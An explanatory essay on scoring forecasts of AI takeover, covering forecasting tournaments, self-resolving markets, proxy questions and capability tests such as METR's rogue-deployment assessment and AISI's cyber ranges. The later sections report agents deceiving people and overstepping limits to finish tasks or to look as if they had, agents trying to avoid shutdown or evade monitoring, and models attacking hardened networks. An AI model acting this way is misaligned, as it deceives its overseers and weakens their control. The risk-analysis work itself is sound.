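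### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, first alone and then in teams. They could win prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For every date after 2030, they gave their own probability and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The organisers scored these predictions of other people's answers.

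Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. The last two columns cover only the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores, which is five people among the AI experts.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts | Top-scoring superforecasters | Top-scoring AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.002% | 0.08% |
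| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.088% | 0.24% |
| Death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.82% | 3% |

"Extinction" here includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. Participants gave all these forecasts in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The forecasts also depended on when people expected powerful AI. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, compared with 0.225% for the same people without that condition. For the AI experts, the figures were 6% and 2%. Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different risks.

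Asking for two numbers improved on the original method because a worried participant could honestly enter 20% as their own forecast and 1% as their prediction of the others' forecasts. But the score rewarded only the prediction of others' forecasts, so participants had no direct reason to take care over their own forecast.

In both groups, people who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to think extinction less likely. If that skill carries over to predicting the distant future, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat experts only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well.

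Another, simpler explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. In a tournament where most participants are sceptical, this assumption gives sceptics good scores and worried participants bad ones, whoever is right about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-run risks. Misjudging other people's views is weak evidence that they are also mistaken about AI.

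They also report that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely moved either side. This is direct evidence against the assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer. (On the tournament questions that have since resolved, both sides underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.)

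### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays traders according to its own last forecast. It works like this:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
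3. The last trader's forecast, *r*, takes the place of the outcome.
4. A trader who moved the forecast from *p* to *q* receives *r* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).
5. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because too few people came after them.

The formula takes a forecast's average log score, calculated as if *r* were the true probability, and subtracts the score the previous forecast would have received. (The average log score is the negative of the cross-entropy.) The last trader has seen everyone else's forecast and has some evidence of their own, so *r* should be better informed than any earlier forecast.

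Suppose that three traders are asked whether AI systems could already disempower humanity, and the market opens at 20%. Each examines different evidence, which has a two-in-three chance of looking alarming if AI has the ability and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't. Alarming evidence therefore doubles the odds, and reassuring evidence halves them. Dana finds alarming evidence and moves the forecast from 20% to 33%. Elias finds more and moves it to 50%. Farah comes last, and will say 67% or 33% depending on what she finds. At $100 per unit of score, the payments are:

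| Trader | Moves the forecast | Paid if Farah says 67% | Paid if Farah says 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | From 20% to 33% | $28 | $5 |
| Elias | From 33% to 50% | $17 | −$6 |
| Farah | From 50% to 67% or 33% | Flat fee | Flat fee |

Elias thinks Farah is equally likely to say either, so he expects her forecast to average 50%, which is what he believes himself. Honesty earns him about $6 on average. If he pretended his evidence was reassuring and said 20%, Farah would believe him and end up at 33% or 11%, and he would expect about $3. Honesty pays better here, but lying still makes money because Farah's forecast determines his payment and he can mislead her.

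A trader can also score higher by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market at 50% where a trader's evidence can lead to a forecast of either 49% or 99%, and the next trader knows almost nothing. A trader whose evidence leads to 49% gets a log score of about −0.693 by reporting it honestly, but about −0.055 by falsely reporting 99%, because the next trader believes the lie and repeats it.

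The solution is to have more traders forecast after the liar, since their independent evidence will gradually outweigh the lie. By the paper's formula, with evidence as weak as Dana's, it takes 62 later traders to guarantee that nobody can expect the final forecast to be more than one percentage point from their true belief. To average 100 properly scored traders plus 62 on a flat fee, the market would have to close with probability 1/162 after each forecast. Manifold's question about an AI loss-of-control incident had attracted only 26 traders by May 2026.

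With enough later traders, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. The proof assumes that:

- traders update perfectly by Bayes' theorem, care only about their average payment, and know this about one another;
- they all start from the same probabilities, including how likely each kind of evidence would be;
- different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what earlier ones saw;
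- once you know the true answer, one trader's evidence tells you nothing about another's;
- no trader's evidence is close to worthless or close to conclusive.

The proof that an ordinary prediction market is honest also relies on most of these assumptions, but they fit AI takeover badly. Traders who have read the same few reports don't have independent evidence, and people who disagree about AI risk mostly differ in their prior beliefs. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered using such a market in a system for group decisions and concluded that it isn't truthful without a shared prior.

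The design gives traders less reason to agree lazily than simply paying them to agree would. If every trader repeats the opening forecast, no one improves on anyone else's forecast, so all the scored traders earn zero.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, and there is still little evidence. Lehmann describes a market on whether psychology findings would replicate, whose organisers paid out at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market was right about 75% of the findings. But the traders thought they were betting on the replication results, so this doesn't show how people behave when they know that only other traders' opinions count.

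Two papers propose alternatives. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) suggests a play-money market that picks the winning side at random, using the final price as the probability. If the price ends at 5%, Yes has a 5% chance of winning. The paper's argument that traders would share what they know is partly informal. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market in which people submit evidence as well as bets, and the evidence determines the result. This might suit a question about whether AI has a particular skill, though someone would still have to decide what the evidence shows.

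### Forecasting next year's forecast

An organiser can also ask forecasters to predict what a named group will believe in a year. The Resolution Council's founders suggested asking how plausible a particular plan for AI safety would seem to a chosen evaluator in three years. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly asked what share of its expert panel would later describe AI progress as "rapid". If the organiser repeats the exercise every year, the forecasts form a chain that can extend indefinitely, and forecasters are paid each year.

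This works because a reasonable person can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that next year's safety tests go badly. If they do, the panel will put the risk of takeover at 40%, and otherwise at 10%. The average is (1/3) × 40 + (2/3) × 10, or 20%, so the panel should already be saying 20% today. If it says 12%, forecasters can make money by predicting the rise, and everyone else learns that the panel's estimate is probably too low by its own standards, even though nobody can observe the milestone.

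But this method requires a panel to survey next year. Suppose the risk of a takeover by 2040 is 20%, including a 5% risk of one in the next twelve months that would leave nobody to answer the survey. If the panel survives, the remaining risk is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 16%. A forecaster who is paid only if the survey takes place should therefore say 16%, not 20%. Each forecast in the chain leaves out a year of risk in this way. The organiser could ask about the missing 5% separately, but a forecaster who answered Yes could never collect a payment for being right.

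A point of no return doesn't have this problem, because people would still be around to answer, but they might not answer well. In Kokotajlo's story about persuasion tools, the point of no return passes because people get worse at working out what is true. Forecasters in a chained forecast would then score best by predicting what the panel had been persuaded to believe.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

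All four methods reward agreement with somebody, so none of them penalizes an error that everybody shares. Reciprocal scoring shows this most clearly. If each person's forecast is the truth plus a shared error *b* plus some random error of their own, the other team's median is roughly the truth plus *b*. Subtracting that median from a person's forecast cancels both the truth and *b*, so the score depends only on the random error.

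If the real risk is 10% and everyone says 1%, everyone gets a perfect score, and only someone who switched to 10% would do badly. Likewise, in the market example, you can calculate every payment to Dana and Elias without knowing whether AI systems can disempower humanity. All three traders would be paid as usual even if their evidence came from the same misleading report.

In a second study, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19, with and without each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. But their combined median forecast for total deaths was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were just under 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

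The 2020 total was at least within the range they thought plausible, near their 75th percentile. Some of their rankings also match later research, which found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. Other rankings don't, such as their choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, because several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Agreement between two teams is therefore poor evidence that either is right. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the difference was only about 15% on average.

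Defenders of these methods accept much of this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores based on other people's opinions a "silver standard" and real outcomes the gold standard. They would trust opinion-based scores only where these demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help to predict things that people can check. They also suggest *shadowing*, in which an organiser asks for a reciprocal forecast alongside every question that will eventually have an answer. Over the years this would show how well the two kinds of score agree, and how far ahead that agreement holds. They are wary of very long-range forecasts under any scoring method, and expect most of the benefit to come from the next five to ten years.

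Shadowing is sensible, and the alternative is often no score at all, but it can validate a method only on the sort of question that has answers. A team that predicts oil prices well has had years of practice at it, while none of its members has ever seen an AI takeover. They could do well on every shadowed question and still share a mistake about takeover.

Validation is limited even on questions with answers. In 2025, Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods, judged the evidence for them "sparse and weak", and advised against using them in science, policy or business yet. In an early test of a related method, people who played repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. A control group on flat pay was more honest. However, the game made collusion easy, and telling the truth took no effort.

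Newer results are more encouraging. In a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues, scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved their accuracy on low-probability events about as much as scoring them on outcomes. In another 2025 experiment, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people to guess which of two boxes was the right one, and let them do extra work to draw marbles from that box before answering. People whose pay depended on one another's answers did more of this work than people on flat pay, but less than people betting on the real answer. The extra work made their guesses better than those of people on flat pay. Scoring people using other people's answers can make them try harder, which helps when there is evidence to find.

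Organisers may soon be able to score people against a panel of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems now probably match superforecasters on its test of forecasting ability. An AI panel would be cheap, available at any hour and easy to keep the same from year to year. But models trained on much the same text are likely to share many errors. And if the question is whether AI systems are about to take over, any system planning to do so would have a good reason to give a low probability.

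## Choosing proxy questions by how much they would change a forecast

An organiser can ask about an earlier event that anyone will be able to check, instead of scoring takeover forecasts against other people's opinions. A useful proxy question has an answer that forecasters can't already predict and that would change their forecast of takeover. Most such events make poor proxies. It's uncertain whether an AI-generated film will win a major award, but few people would change their forecast of takeover because of it. An AI system killing a million people next month would change a lot of forecasts, but hardly anyone expects it, so people will learn very little from the answer, which will almost certainly be No.

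### Value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute combines these two requirements in a measure called value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the danger from the answer to the proxy question. You need three probabilities to calculate it:

- *p*, your current forecast of the danger;
- *c*, the chance that the proxy question resolves Yes;
- *y*, your forecast of the danger if it does.

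Your forecast after a No, *n*, follows from these, because your two possible future forecasts have to average out to your current one:

*n* = (*p* − *c* × *y*) / (1 − *c*).

If *n* comes out negative, your three answers contradict one another. The next step is to measure how far each answer would move you, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(*a*, *b*) = *a* × log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) × log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

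This is how much someone's average log score improves when they switch from forecast *b* to forecast *a*, if *a* is right. The value of information weights the two possible moves by how likely they are:

VOI = *c* × D(*y*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*n*, *p*).

Take someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. They give a proxy question a 30% chance of Yes, which would raise their forecast to 34%. A No would then lower it to (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.34) / 0.70, or 14%. The move to 34% is worth 0.077 bits and the move to 14% is worth 0.018 bits, so the value of information is

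0.30 × 0.077 + 0.70 × 0.018 ≈ 0.036 bits.

An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of this person's uncertainty, which is −0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 × log₂ 0.8, or 0.722 bits. The proxy question therefore provides about 5% of the information the oracle would. The share is small, even though a Yes would raise the forecast by 14 percentage points, because someone at 34% or 14% is still very unsure what will happen. If Yes had only a 3% chance and would still raise the forecast to 34%, the question would provide about a third of 1% of the oracle's information.

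The percentage lets us compare questions across people, but it doesn't show how much each person has left to learn. Someone at 25% has about 70 times as much uncertainty as someone at 0.1%, so 5% of the maximum is much more information for the first person.

### What each side would learn from

Rosenberg and colleagues used this measure in their 2023 adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried participants looked for cruxes, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of a later, larger one. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and they summarised each other's views and suggested cruxes. From about 250 ideas, the organisers wrote 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four more detailed ones that took about an hour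 each.

The two sides barely converged, and their median forecasts of catastrophe ended at 0.12% and 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

The table gives the median value of information for some of the questions, as a percentage of what an oracle would provide.

| By 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
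| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their forecast of catastrophe | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100 | 0.43% | 1.15% |
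| Superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. That makes sense, because those people would presumably have seen convincing new evidence. But the question isn't much help to someone choosing what to monitor, who still wouldn't know what evidence to look for.

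Economic growth was a surprisingly weak crux. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the US had grown by over 4% a year in the late 1990s without advanced AI. A more extreme question, whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, was worth 8.9% to the median worried participant. If the answer were Yes, ten participants across both groups would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecast. Some thought such growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI.

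An impressive result can also be uninformative. In 2023, the worried group gave a 33% chance that in 2030 an AI system would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters, and the sceptics gave 19%. This outcome now looks much more likely. But based on the participants' 2023 answers, it would leave the median worried participant's forecast at 26% and the median sceptic's at 0.2%.

When people say how much an event would change their forecast, they are predicting their own reaction, and they may be wrong. The worried group mostly didn't expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously. Answers also depended on how long people thought about a question. One crux was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than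 the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median worried participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When they spent an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast without any disasters.

### Which answers would bring people together

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the *value of discrimination*, which is how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. They measure the disagreement between forecasts *a* and *b* as

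J(*a*, *b*) = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*).

This adds what the first person would gain by adopting the second person's forecast, if the second is right, to what the second would gain in the opposite case. The value of discrimination is then

VOD = J now − (*m* × J after a Yes + (1 − *m*) × J after a No),

where *m* is the pair's combined probability of a Yes, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means that they expect to disagree less, and a negative result means that they expect to disagree more.

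The best question on this measure was about METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant, counting both a quick and a detailed version. The next best question, on whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without being asked, was the strongest for only seven.

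The median pair for the METR question had the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake gave it a 15% chance of Yes and Yael gave it 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. Their forecasts of catastrophe were:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A Yes would push them further apart. The question brings them together on average only because a No is more likely and would reassure Yael. By the formula, their disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues present as 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives only about 1.0 point. By either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would remain, even though this was one of the best cruxes that 22 people could find in eight weeks.

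The METR question doesn't close until the end of 2030. A Yes could come at any time before then, but a No can't come until the deadline, and a No would do the most to bring the two sides together. A Yes would also be hard to interpret, because some of the worried participants said it would reassure them by showing that testers were catching dangerous abilities in time. The next section covers a relevant assessment that METR published in 2026.

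### Getting better questions from experts

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a more systematic way to find good proxy questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with someone's current forecast and branches at each event that would change it. Interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by around 2030 and would change their forecast. Assuming that event happened, they named another for a later date, and then a third, giving a new forecast at each step.

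The team turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters rated each one in about a minute, and the team used these ratings to help choose a shortlist for more careful forecasts. Eleven worried experts then forecast some of the shortlisted questions too.

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 expert-derived questions they rated carefully were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the expert interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most popular of the Manifold questions, about AI-made films, had 1,023 traders and a value of information of 0.00%.

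The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms. Their users choose questions for their interest or importance, not for how much the answers would change a forecast of extinction. The same eight superforecasters had also helped select the expert-derived questions, while the team chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The comparison is still good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to choosing a proxy.

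The table shows some of the highest-rated questions and their scores, which are again percentages of what an oracle would provide. These scores are averages instead of medians.

| Question | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" | 3.55% | 1.26% |
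| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think small groups will be able to make a pathogen that threatens extinction | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, investment in AI is high but safety is poor and gets little political attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
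| By 2070, nobody has built an aligned AGI | 0.37% | 14.71% |

"Administrative disempowerment" here means that AI systems shut many people out of an important part of life, for example by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The question's high average value among superforecasters comes almost entirely from one person, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question's value was 25% of the maximum for that person and averaged about 0.5% for the other seven.

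The two groups also interpreted the last question differently. A world without aligned AGI in 2070 made the experts more worried on average but the superforecasters less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters thought such a world would probably have no AGI at all.

The experts would learn much more from questions about 2050 and later, which averaged 5.9% of the maximum, than from questions about 2030, which averaged 0.6%. This is a problem for anyone who wants an early warning, because someone who expects a point of no return in the 2030s can't wait until 2070 to find out whether AGI is aligned.

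### Clusters, indices and counting twice

Since no single proxy question is very informative, forecasters can use a question cluster, a set of smaller questions that together help answer a larger one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has developed a way to turn clusters into indices. CSET breaks a broad scenario into trends, then chooses measurable signs of each trend for a crowd to forecast. It combines these forecasts into an index that shows which way the world seems to be heading.

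Proxies overlap, which makes choosing them difficult. In the earlier example, a Yes raises the forecast from 20% to 34%, roughly doubling the odds. If a second proxy question is just as informative and provides independent evidence, two Yes answers raise the forecast to about 51%. But if the second question is about the same event, perhaps because both depend on the same METR report, the forecast should stay at 34%. Counting both answers would make it about 17 points too high.

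Multiplying the effects of separate questions can greatly overstate their combined effect. When the superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study considered one question at a time, a Yes multiplied their forecast of extinction by an average of 13 for administrative disempowerment, 23 for the million deaths, 2.4 for the power-seeking system and 1.9 for the pathogens. Together these make a factor of about 1,400, which would raise their average starting forecast of 0.25% to roughly 350%. Seven of them later gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of Yes and No. If all four questions resolved Yes, their average forecast would rise by a factor of only 10.7, from 0.94% to about 10%. Overlap between the questions explains only part of the difference, because a few extreme answers also inflated the separate averages.

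Asking about every combination avoids double counting, but the work grows quickly. Four questions have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024. It takes less work to choose the most informative question first, then ask how much each of the others would add once you knew its answer. The 2023 collaboration didn't do this. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its cruxes are probably correlated and that it doesn't know how people would react to several at once, so the percentages in its results shouldn't be added together.

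An index can give something too much weight by counting it in several measures. Suppose four of an index's five measures track investment in AI and the fifth tracks safety. If an investment boom raises each of the first four by 2 points while safety stays the same, a simple average rises by 1.6 points. Averaging the investment measures first, then giving investment and safety equal weight, produces a rise of 1 point. The second method is better if the four measures mostly reflect the same boom, although someone still has to decide how much investment and safety should each count.

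### When both sides expect the same events

Better questions may not settle the disagreement about AI risk, because the two sides often expect similar things in the near future. In the 2023 collaboration, the worried group gave a 65% chance that AI would reliably write long, bug-free programs by 2030, and the sceptics gave 70%. Both gave a 5% chance that experts would agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment.

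If two people give a proxy question the same chance of Yes, and their answers are consistent, its value of discrimination can't be positive. Suppose a worried person at 20% and a sceptic at 1% both give a question a 30% chance of Yes. A Yes would move them to 34% and 2.4%, and a No would move them to 14% and 0.4%. The gap between them would be 31.6 points after a Yes and 13.6 after a No. Weighted by probability, that averages to 19 points, the same as now. Each person's possible forecasts have to average to their current one, so the gap does too. People can expect a question to narrow their disagreement only if they disagree about how likely a Yes is, as Blake and Yael did.

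Low forecasts also limit how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be 1% or higher. One sceptic in the collaboration noticed a similar problem in their own forecast. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that it was probably already too low and raised it tenfold.

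Even a clear Yes may mean different things to each side. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI system will resist being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system fighting off a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that barely meets the criteria. More detailed criteria would help, but the two sides could still disagree about what the incident meant for the rest of the century.

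Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers by the end of 2030. If one side has forecast them much better, that will be some reason to trust its judgement about AI, though not necessarily about 2100. Both sides will get the same score on questions where they gave the same probability.

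## Using capability tests and incidents as proxies for takeover ability

In 2023, the question that most narrowed the gap between sceptics and worried forecasters was whether METR would find AI systems that can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR has since looked for something similar inside the leading AI companies.

### Means, motive and opportunity

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the group access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. Like a detective, it asked whether they had the means, the motive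 and the opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the answers:

- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to get the job done, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.
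- **Opportunity.** Company monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. The best models also had to reason in words to solve hard problems, which gave monitors something to read.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

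The second half of METR's finding, that agents couldn't avoid shutdown, is more useful for judging takeover. Agents that can't survive one company's efforts to shut them down are unlikely to survive a government's, and they would have to do more than survive to gain power over everyone else. The finding doesn't cover every route to takeover, since people might openly hand power to AI systems, which then wouldn't need to hide. The agents' inability to avoid shutdown supports answering No to the 2023 question so far.

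The finding also goes out of date quickly. It is evidence about March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The terms of METR's access could also limit how well repeated reports work as an alarm. Any company could withdraw before publication without METR revealing that it had. If the company with the worst results did so, the published findings about the others would look reassuring. METR also let companies redact private information. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

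### How a company turns a danger into a test result

Some AI companies set danger thresholds for their own models. They start with a harm they want to prevent, work out which abilities a model would need to cause it, and choose tests for those abilities. A threshold defined this way is much easier to check than "could disempower humanity", but each step leaves out part of the original concern.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The definition doesn't include losing control of AI, so it applies equally to a perfectly obedient model and a power-seeking one.

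After preliminary tests of its Astra model, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that threshold. A forecasting question about company thresholds has to specify whether "cannot rule out" counts or only "has reached". A cautious company may say it cannot rule out a level long before its model reaches it, so such statements are a likely source of false alarms.

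OpenAI released a model rated "Critical" after testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily. A forecaster might have expected such a model to stay in the laboratory. The threshold affected how the company protected the model, but the company evidently didn't think that crossing it put humanity in danger of losing control.

Biological thresholds are less directly related to takeover, because they mainly concern what people could do with a model's help. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that aren't novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos but doubted that such tests would predict a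 sudden jump in ability. The same doubt applies to tests of hacking, where there has already been a large jump.

### A hardened network with nobody defending it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack by having them attack simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

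AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's official cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had planted a way into its earlier networks, but not into this one. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems and gave them no other guidance. The models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks.

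GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Twelve successes don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, but if its true success rate were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

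Going from no successes to no failures within one generation of models looks like the kind of step Mowshowitz had in mind. Part of the reason may be that the chance of failure compounds over a long attack. If a model has to get all 32 steps of an attack right, it will finish about 3% of its attempts at 90% reliability per step, and about 72% at 99%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap if testers only record whether the whole attack succeeded. Counting completed steps, as AISI did for The Last Ones, gives earlier warning.

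The test's biggest gap is that nobody was trying to stop the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion. Speed and stealth therefore mattered much less than they would in a real attack. The table shows how much difference a security team could make if it had a fixed chance each hour of detecting and removing the intruder, using real run times and invented detection rates.

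| Run | Hours | Chance of finishing if detection is 2% an hour | If detection is 10% an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 | 90% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 | 42% | 1% |

The two models have the same perfect score on Zero Energy, but at the higher detection rate one would be about 18 times as likely as the other to finish a typical run. And even a 20% chance isn't very comforting. An attacker who tried ten separate networks at those odds would have an 89% chance of getting into at least one, for at most about $1,700 at the median cost of $168 a run. (This assumes that the first victims don't warn the rest.)

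In March, METR also identified stealth and anticipating opponents among AI's weaknesses. The most impressive test result of 2026 therefore doesn't show whether AI has improved on one of the weaknesses that had been limiting it.

Several other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But Zero Energy lacked the old, forgotten systems that real companies have, which often help attackers. AISI also thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results.

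Breaking into a company's network falls far short of disempowering humanity. The company can disconnect its machines and restore its backups, and controlling its computers doesn't give an AI system control of its staff or an army. The result is more relevant to one step in a takeover, setting up a rogue deployment. That requires computers that the AI system's developer can't switch off, and a system that can break into hardened networks for a few hundred dollars is more likely to find some.

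### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, US intelligence agencies listed preparations that would probably come before an attack, such as moving forces or stockpiling equipment, and watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this method, called indications and warning, to AI. An *indicator* is a behaviour to watch for, and an *indication* is evidence that the behaviour is happening.

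They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, gradual drift away from safe behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation. The last of these means that a model has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Analysts would combine the evidence into a warning level:

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
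| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real incidents, or two indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
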